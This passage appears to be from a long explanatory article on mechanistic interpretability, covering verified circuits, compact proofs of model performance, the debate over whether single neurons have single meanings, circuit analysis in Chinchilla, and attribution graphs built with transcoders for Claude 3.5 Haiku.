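| Handwritten digits | 0.3 seconds | 19% | 10 minutes | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| Everyday objects | 0.2 seconds | 47% | 50 minutes | 16.5 and 19.2 |
| Traffic signs | 0.1 seconds | 28% | 17 minutes | 28.9 and 29.6 |
| TaxiNet, a verification benchmark | 0.01 seconds | 10% | 3 minutes | 5.8 and 6.8 |

All the verified circuits hold throughout the range by construction. They are only slightly larger than the others, but guaranteeing that they hold takes a lot of computing.

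Hadad and colleagues also show how a search that removes one part at a time can get stuck. Suppose one neuron computes x₂, two others each compute x₁, and the output is the XOR of all three. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one neuron changes the output, which makes all three look essential. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves a single neuron that gives the right answer.

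To look for the smallest circuit, they first find small groups of parts such that every working circuit includes at least one part from each group. They then compute the smallest set that includes at least one part from every group. This step is NP-complete, but modern solvers often handle it well. In some runs, the verifier confirmed that this set was a working circuit, which proves that no smaller one exists. So a problem that is intractable in general can be solved for some trained networks, though these are far smaller than a language model.

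Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to GPT-2 and other language models of up to about 2 billion parameters, but only one layer at a time. They bounded how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the residual stream could differ from the original when words are replaced with synonyms. In layer 1 of GPT-2, they could typically guarantee an error below 1 for every number in the stream. The guarantees were weaker in later layers, and deliberate attacks found actual errors there too, so the weaker guarantees were not only a result of loose bounds. Retraining the autoencoder with verification in mind cut the guaranteed error in layer 6 by about 90%.

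Current verifiers can't propagate a range of inputs through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff built the range for each layer from the activations of example sentences. Their guarantees cover only those ranges.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Proofs can also measure how good an explanation is. Running a model on every possible input proves exactly how accurate the model is, but it requires a great deal of computing and no understanding of how the model works. Researchers who have that understanding should be able to prove something similar in fewer steps.

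Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers that differed only in their random starting parameters. Each model had a single attention head and no MLP layers or layer normalisation. It received four numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. They all used much the same method, in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention to it by about 3.4.

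Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, which a computer applied to every model. The table shows four of them. Unexplained dimensions are the values that a proof must still take from the model because the explanation doesn't supply them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
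| Use the separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use the way attention grows with the number | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of sums | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The second proof saves work by checking only inputs with at most three different numbers. The head's output is a weighted average, so if the model answers 50 on every sequence that combines 50 and 30 with only 7s or with only 12s, it must also answer 50 when both 7s and 12s appear, as in the input 7, 50, 12, 30.

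The third proof is shorter still because it groups together all numbers well below the largest, but it has to assume the worst case for each group. The fourth shows how much such assumptions can weaken the guarantee. When two parts of a sum depend on the same number, a crude proof may assume different values of that number in each part, a combination that no real input produces. Avoiding some of these impossible combinations doubled the guaranteed accuracy and barely lengthened the proof.

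Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, so neither length nor accuracy is enough to judge a proof by itself. For example, a very short proof can guarantee an accuracy of almost zero, which is uninformative. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that the explanation fitted more closely. The guarantee is a useful check on an explanation because an omission weakens it, whereas two omissions can cancel out in an ordinary faithfulness test.

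### Why small unexplained errors compound

A proof has to allow for the worst values that the unexplained parts of a model could take, while a test with mean ablation does not. Suppose 100 unexplained effects each move a score up or down by 0.1. If the directions are random, the total is usually around 1, but a proof that doesn't establish anything about the directions has to allow for a total of 10.

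Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a one-layer model. The matrix that determines attention is a product of four smaller matrices, and one pattern in it is about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only that pattern causes little error. But multiplying out the matrices makes the proof longer. When they instead simplified each of the four separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

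With more layers, each layer can also magnify the errors from earlier ones. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the rule

error after layer l ≤ K · (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l

where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is about 41. If K were 1, it would be 0.12.

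Real errors seem to grow much less than this. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why, in which case a model could work reliably without a short proof that it does. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens. Such arguments might give useful estimates for large models, but would be less reassuring about rare inputs on which errors do compound.

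### Proofs from learned features

Gross and colleagues had to work out their proofs by hand. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, researchers extended the approach in 2025 to networks that compute group operations, which are rules for combining elements such as rotations. For these networks too, a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee from a proof of the same length.

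The 2026 paper describes how to build such a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. Its main experiments use a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. The method gives meaningful guarantees within single MLP layers, but not for the whole model.

Much of the error comes from the nonlinear MLP layers, where several features usually feed the same neuron. The proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and treats the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies on average 30% of the total strength of the features' inputs to a neuron. A training penalty on the others raised its share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. With a penalty, the strongest features alone preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance in one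 MLP layer, up from 10% without one. Even with every feature included, the reconstructions got worse in later layers. They recovered over 90% of the first MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions but only 13% of the last layer's.

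## Whether single neurons have single meanings

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found explains none of the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small's MLP layers. One way to fill that gap is to write a short description of what each neuron detects, but this works only if most neurons detect one thing.

Many neurons seem to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. If most neurons are like that, a high activation doesn't show what the network has detected. By 2023 the common view was that most neurons are polysemantic, and this is the main reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to find features spread across many neurons. In the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that this view was largely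 mistaken.

### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can learn to do this. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were rarely absent, the network kept the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

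Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart. Suppose each direction is an arrow of length 1, and the network stores the active features by adding up their arrows. To read feature k back out, it measures how far the total reaches along arrow k, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a ReLU. With a bias of −0.309, the result is

feature k = ReLU(Σ (over active j) of cos(angle between j and k) − 0.309)

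The cosine is 1 for the feature itself, 0.309 for either neighbour, and −0.809 for the two features further away. The bias therefore exactly cancels the false signal from one active neighbour.

| Active features | Result for each active feature | Result for the others |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 − 0.309 = 0.691 | 0 |
| Two neighbours | 1 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 1 | 0 |
| Two that are not neighbours | 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which becomes 0 | 0.309 for the one between them, 0 for the rest |
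| All five | 0, because the arrows cancel | |

The network recovers a single active feature at about 70% of its true strength, with no false signals. But when two features that aren't neighbours are active together, they largely cancel each other, and the network outputs the inactive feature between them instead of either one. This happens for half of the ten possible pairs.

The pentagon is therefore worthwhile only if features are rarely active together. An alternative is a network that stores two features exactly and always outputs the average value for each of the other three. In this example, the five features are equally important, take only the values 0 and 1, and switch on independently. If each is active on 10% of inputs, the total squared error averages 0.12 for the pentagon and 0.27 for the alternative. If each is active on half of inputs, the pentagon's error averages 1.47 and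 the alternative's 0.75.

Two dimensions also leave little room. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. With the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream, overlaps can be much smaller than in a pentagon. Text also seems to suit the scheme, since specific subjects such as Dallas or the Gospel of John appear in few sentences. Still, Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what their results implied for real networks.

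### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The two numbers in the toy model are not neurons in the usual sense, because rotating the whole pentagon and the reading directions by the same angle would leave the outputs unchanged. Much the same is true of the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect its individual numbers to mean anything. In an MLP layer, however, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations would change the result. Elhage and colleagues call axes like these a *privileged basis*. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons, but superposition works against that alignment.

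Superposition is not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three others, the simplest of which needs only two neurons and two features. Suppose a cat raises the activation of both neurons, while a car raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons respond to cats and cars, but the two features are at right angles, so they don't interfere. The network has enough neurons for both features, but the features don't line up with individual neurons. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a network has too few neurons for its features.

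### The evidence against neurons

Two results from 2023 did much to discredit neurons as units of explanation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, researchers at Anthropic studied a small one-layer language model and scored its neurons out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls both results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and thinks that better tools and newer models give very different results.

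Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examines AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Explanations of its single neurons were less complete and less interpretable than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. *NeuronScope* (January 2026) assumes that many neurons in language models are polysemantic. It uses several AI agents to separate each neuron's meanings and revise the explanations against the neuron's real activations. On three open models, the revised explanations matched the activations better than explanations written in a single pass.

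A low score in such tests can mean that the neuron has no clear meaning, or that it has one the rater missed. These cases are hard to tell apart, so there was still reason to re-examine the old examples.

### Cammarata's rereading

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in networks being easy to interpret. The essay appeared in October 2026, runs to about 26,000 words, and is framed as a working hypothesis. It rejects several pieces of evidence that Cammarata had helped produce.

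According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron detects one thing, though later layers would need other neurons to tell a cat from a car.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought this stored the car feature where later neurons could recover it, and the circuit became the original example of superposition. Cammarata has since concluded that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

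The essay also describes new experiments, which are better evidence than new interpretations of existing images. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

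Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. This is not what we would expect if lack of space forces a network to combine unrelated things, because the smallest versions should then have the most confusing neurons.

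Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity in language models to what the essay calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron gradually comes to detect more patterns during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then went on to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic.

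Modern MLP layers multiply two signals at each neuron, so a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata treats each sign as a separate *pole* that may have its own meaning. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

Those percentages depend heavily on what counts as one function, as Cammarata admits. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak activations makes its range look wider. The auditing tool examined only the preceding text, so the neuron also seemed to have some unrelated functions until someone noticed that it often fires when the next word is "boat".

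That correction is fair, but it also shows how much freedom the auditor has. An ingenious auditor can link almost any two things, and "iy" and "do it yourself" seem related only because Cammarata watched the neuron develop. It would help to know how often the same auditors find a link between random texts.

### Silencing most of the neurons

Goodfire published its technical results in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like Kimi K3, uses only a few of its experts for each token. For every token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

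The set of silenced neurons changes from token to token, and a neuron that does nothing for one may be essential for the next, so nobody could simply delete 92% of the model. The 2.9% rise in loss is also not quite as small as it sounds. If the loss were 2, it would rise by 0.058, and Heimersheim estimated that a slightly smaller gap in GPT-2 small was like losing a fifth of the parameters. Still, the result suggests that someone explaining one prediction can ignore most neurons, and that the weak activations that make neurons look confusing may often matter little.

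A neuron can play the same role in two texts that look unrelated. Tigges and colleagues therefore also traced which earlier parts of the model activated each neuron and which later parts used its output, then grouped the neuron's activations into *modes* according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that had far more effect than the rest.

One exception is a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. The two words have similar endings, so one could call this two meanings or one spelling pattern that covers both. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

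They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. AI agents could use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

The most demanding test removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, token by token. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. It is a much better test than distinguishing relevant text from random text, which may require only a rough idea of the topic. A description that just said "American places" might do well on that easier test, because few random passages mention any. Checking whether the neuron detects Colorado in particular would also require passages about Utah and Wyoming.

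### More active neurons in larger models

All of these measurements came from one model. Later in November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the sparsity test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured the smallest share of neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same thing happened in all four families of models without mixture-of-experts layers.

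| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Some of this rise may come from how it was measured. Larger models have a lower loss, so a tolerance of 2.9% of that loss is smaller in absolute terms. Still, anyone trying to follow everything a model does to predict one word has far more to follow in a larger model, even if every neuron has one clear meaning.

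inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in Goodfire's model. The original figure leaves out one expert that the model uses for every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together does better, and needs 12% for the same rise in loss.

Experts may make neurons look more specialised than they are. A router chooses which experts process each token, so the neurons in an expert receive only certain kinds of token. If a router sent one expert nothing but computer code, all of that expert's neurons would seem to specialise in code. In two models with experts, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting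 the tokens. Goodfire's model may be different because its router depends much less on which token it receives, but inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on it.

The post's title overstates its results. The post measures how many neurons a model needs, not how many meanings each neuron has. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a token even if each had a perfect one-line description. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure.

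### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Most of the evidence so far concerns what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead examined the meaning of the fixed list of numbers that a neuron adds to the residual stream. They did this work during a fellowship at Anthropic.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" to the residual stream when the prompt is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated meanings if judged by what activates it, but only one if judged by its effect. An automated description of when it fires does not include "John".

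Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same in most of those layers. That would make neurons in different parts of a model much easier to compare.

Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a fact may have no single location and still be traceable. This is useful outside support for Goodfire's position, although someone still has to judge which concepts are unrelated.

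In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap also used the neurons to detect harmful text. This worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' outputs to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as effectively as methods that need training.

### Circuits made of neurons

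A neuron's description helps explain a behaviour only if we also know what the neuron does in that behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits made of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The work preceded Cammarata's essay and took place mostly at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

Their first task was subject-verb agreement with another noun between the subject and the verb. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked neurons by multiplying each one's activation by a slope, as in attribution patching, but first froze the attention weights, the normalisation divisor and part of each neuron's nonlinear function at their values on that sentence. This method usually found better circuits than averaging slopes at ten points, and needed one backward run instead of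 ten.

About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, although the model has roughly 459,000 at each token position. Removing only those 200 destroyed the preference almost as completely as removing every neuron. Sparse autoencoders gave circuits of about the same size, but the autoencoders have to be trained first and only approximately reconstruct the activations.

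Earlier researchers had found neurons much less efficient, partly because they had often used the output of the MLP layer, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Arora and colleagues then asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their program selected 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 whose automated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, for capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying the name of a capital, and saying "Austin". Researchers at Anthropic had used transcoders to find matching groups in a different model.

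Researchers tested the groups by *steering* them, which means multiplying the activations in each group by a chosen number. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of some other state. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for states. In most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. Since these changes affect the model's output, the descriptions are more than labels for patterns in the text.

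However, some of the neurons' descriptions match their roles only loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The 23 neurons were also chosen from 257 because they were easy to describe, so they make the circuit look tidier than it is. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

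The connections between neurons are even harder to interpret. For subject-verb agreement, the researchers started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and removed the weaker connections between them. They needed about 100,000 connections to recover more than 80% of the model's preference. They also left the attention heads running, so the circuit doesn't explain what those heads do. Other sets might also produce the same answers, as Yavuz found with smaller groups of neurons.

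### Labels and computations

Suppose a neuron fires whenever the answer to an addition ends in 7. It has one meaning, and a short description would predict its activation perfectly. But the description doesn't explain how the model adds, because the earlier layers must already have worked out the last digit. Even if every neuron in GPT-2 small had an equally accurate description, we would still have to explain the 623 million virtual weights between them and the routes through attention heads.

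This is why estimates of how much researchers understand can differ so much. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that he thinks Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles with one main job. Both estimates could be roughly right, because knowing a neuron's job is only a small part of knowing how a model computes an answer.

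ARC, Hilton's organisation, applies an unusually strict standard for understanding a network. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 and failed. Recording what every unit does on any input is easy in a network that small, so the obstacle must be working out why the units together give the right answer.

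According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Both spoke in October, before Goodfire published its measurements. The measurements partly address Potts's complaint that the essay was a hunch, but barely address his complaint about the underlying problems. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

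The choice of texts also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that safety researchers mainly want to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and that success on familiar text may not carry over. It suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt. Knowing that a neuron fires on Texas adds little by that standard when the question already mentions Dallas.

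## Explaining larger models directly and through simplified copies

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether the methods Wang and colleagues had used on GPT-2 small would work on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads (64 in each of its 80 layers), compared with 144 in GPT-2 small.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

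In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. One prompt contains a question about when Marx thought religion would disappear, lists four answers labelled A to D, and stops just before the letter of the correct answer. The model has to work out which answer is right and then find its letter. A 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, but scored 32% when judged on the text of the answers. The full model chose the right letter 68% of the time.

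Lieberum and colleagues studied only how the model finds the right answer's letter, not how it knows the answer. They calculated how much each head and each MLP layer adds directly to the right letter's logit. Of these 5,200 parts, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the total positive effect. Patching all 45 at once from one question into another was enough to make the model give the first question's letter most of the time.

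Some of these heads attend from the last token to the correct label and copy it, much as the name movers copy "Mary". Earlier heads collect information from the text of the correct answer, which guides the copying heads' attention.

The information the heads use was harder to identify. Lieberum and colleagues could reduce the copying heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting their performance, and in that space the keys for the four labels formed a tetrahedron. They guessed that the dimensions encode an item's place in a list. But when they relabelled the answers with random letters, such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads therefore seem to use both an item's place in the list and something specific to the letters A to D.

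The search worked well on a model this large, but it covered only the end of the circuit, and only six subjects on which Chinchilla performs well. The two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when patched, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this.

### Attention type and the spread of a circuit

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that how widely a circuit spreads across a model's parts depends more on the type of attention than on the model's size, although researchers often expect circuits to spread further as models grow. In standard attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In *grouped query attention*, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. For example, Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values.

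Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table shows how many heads had to be ablated, starting with the most important, to destroy 80% of a model's performance.

| Model | Choosing between two names | Continuing a repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | can't do the task | 135 |
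| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The table covers only facts that every model in the family knew. When Venkatesh instead tested each Pythia model on all the facts it knew, the count fell with model size, from 135 to 36 to 4. So the circuits did not consistently spread out as the models grew.

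The case for attention type is weaker because Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data and tokens, and they received differently worded factual questions. Venkatesh accepts that only comparing matched models could isolate the effect of attention type. The counts aren't quite comparable either, because removing one shared set of values in Qwen2.5 disrupts six or seven heads at once.

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Removing it may simply corrupt the input to all later layers, as removing the first MLP layer does in GPT-2 small. Venkatesh's control for the name task removed heads from the middle of the model, which would not reveal this. A small number of critical heads therefore doesn't guarantee a simple circuit, and the study didn't examine what those heads compute.

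### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Explaining a model in terms of its attention heads leaves the MLP layers unexplained. The superposition hypothesis popularized the indirect approach of training a second network to imitate part of the model using features that are easier to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of features. For the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream, it might have 24,576 features, of which only a few dozen are active on any token. It calculates the features' activations f and then an approximation x̂ of the original:

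f = ReLU(x · W_enc + b)

x̂ = f · W_dec + c

Training adjusts both matrices, and the constants b and c, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second penalizes each active feature by λ times its activation. If λ is 0.1, a feature with an activation of 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, so using it lowers the total only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse approximation. Each feature adds a multiple of a fixed direction, one row of W_dec, to the output, and training usually holds the length of these rows fixed. Otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the rows very long.

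An autoencoder describes the stream at one point but not how the features there produce the features in the next layer. That signal has to pass through a nonlinear MLP layer. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the layer. It reads the MLP layer's input x and learns to produce the layer's output, so the error term becomes

‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖²

where ŷ is the transcoder's output. Suppose feature s has activation a, writes along direction d, and a later feature t reads along direction e. Then s adds a(d · e) to the input of t through the residual stream, whatever the other features are doing. The only nonlinear step left in the layer is each feature's own threshold.

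In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later layer. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The training penalty for each feature levels off as its activation grows, so the total penalty is closer to a count of active features.

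Explanations are shorter when each feature can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The merged version is easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the signal step by step, the simplified copy hides this process.

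### Building an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* shows which features led to one output token on one prompt, and how strongly each affected the others. Ameisen and colleagues built theirs in seven steps:

1. Replace every MLP layer with transcoder features.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and normalisation divisors, and hold them fixed in the copy. Features now affect one another's inputs linearly.
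3. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version.
4. Choose an output token and calculate how much each active feature, input token and error term contributes to every later feature and to the token's logit.
5. Prune the features and connections that have little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
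7. Change those features' activations in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

Without the second and third steps, the copy is a poor substitute for the original. The best copy of the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy words.

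The error terms added in the third step supply whatever the transcoder misses, so the copy's output matches the original's exactly, however bad the transcoder is. The match is therefore no evidence that the copy works in the same way, which is why the last step is necessary.

In the fourth step, the strength of a connection is the sending feature's activation times a weight that is fixed for the prompt. The connections into a feature add up to its input. If a "say Austin" feature receives 4 from features for Texas, 3 from features for capitals and −1 from an error term, its input is 6. Like attribution patching, this gives a linear explanation around one prompt, but it treats each transcoder feature as a single step instead of taking slopes through the original MLP layers.

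Pruning has to take indirect influence into account. Ameisen and colleagues first rescale the connections into each part of the graph so that their sizes add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, A² gives the influence along routes with two connections, A³ along routes with three, and so on. The total influence is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, so there is no need to list the routes. If Texas supplies 40% of the input to "say Austin", which supplies half of the input to the answer, that route has a strength of 0.2.

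Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of a graph's parts while reducing the share of behaviour it explains by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of parts and tens of thousands of connections. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that builds such graphs for open models.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it correctly completes with 95. The graph has several parallel paths. In one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which favours answers ending in 5. Other paths use the rough size of the two numbers and lead to features for sums near 92. Together, the paths favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

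The features for pairs of digits are there because one feature can't detect a sum directly. A feature's input is one contribution g from the first number plus another, h, from the second. Suppose a feature responds to both 1+4 and 2+3, which add up to 5. Rearranging the terms gives

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. The model needs an intermediate step that recognises particular pairs. Later features can then combine pairs with the same sum.

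To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of groups of features in the original model. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92. The graph correctly predicted which path would break, but there was no reliable rule for predicting the wrong answer.

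Asking the model would not have revealed any of this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude's explanation of how it adds is the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

Addition is also unusually easy to check, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature responds. When they had looked only at ordinary text, they thought the feature for 6 and 9 detected sums ending in 5. Similar mistakes about refusal features would be much harder to catch, because nobody can list every request a model might refuse.

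### How much the graphs explain

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a series of case studies. The Anthropic researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these describe only a small part of what the model does.

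In one success, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had planned a rhyme in advance. They had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or the transcoder had no features for the plan.

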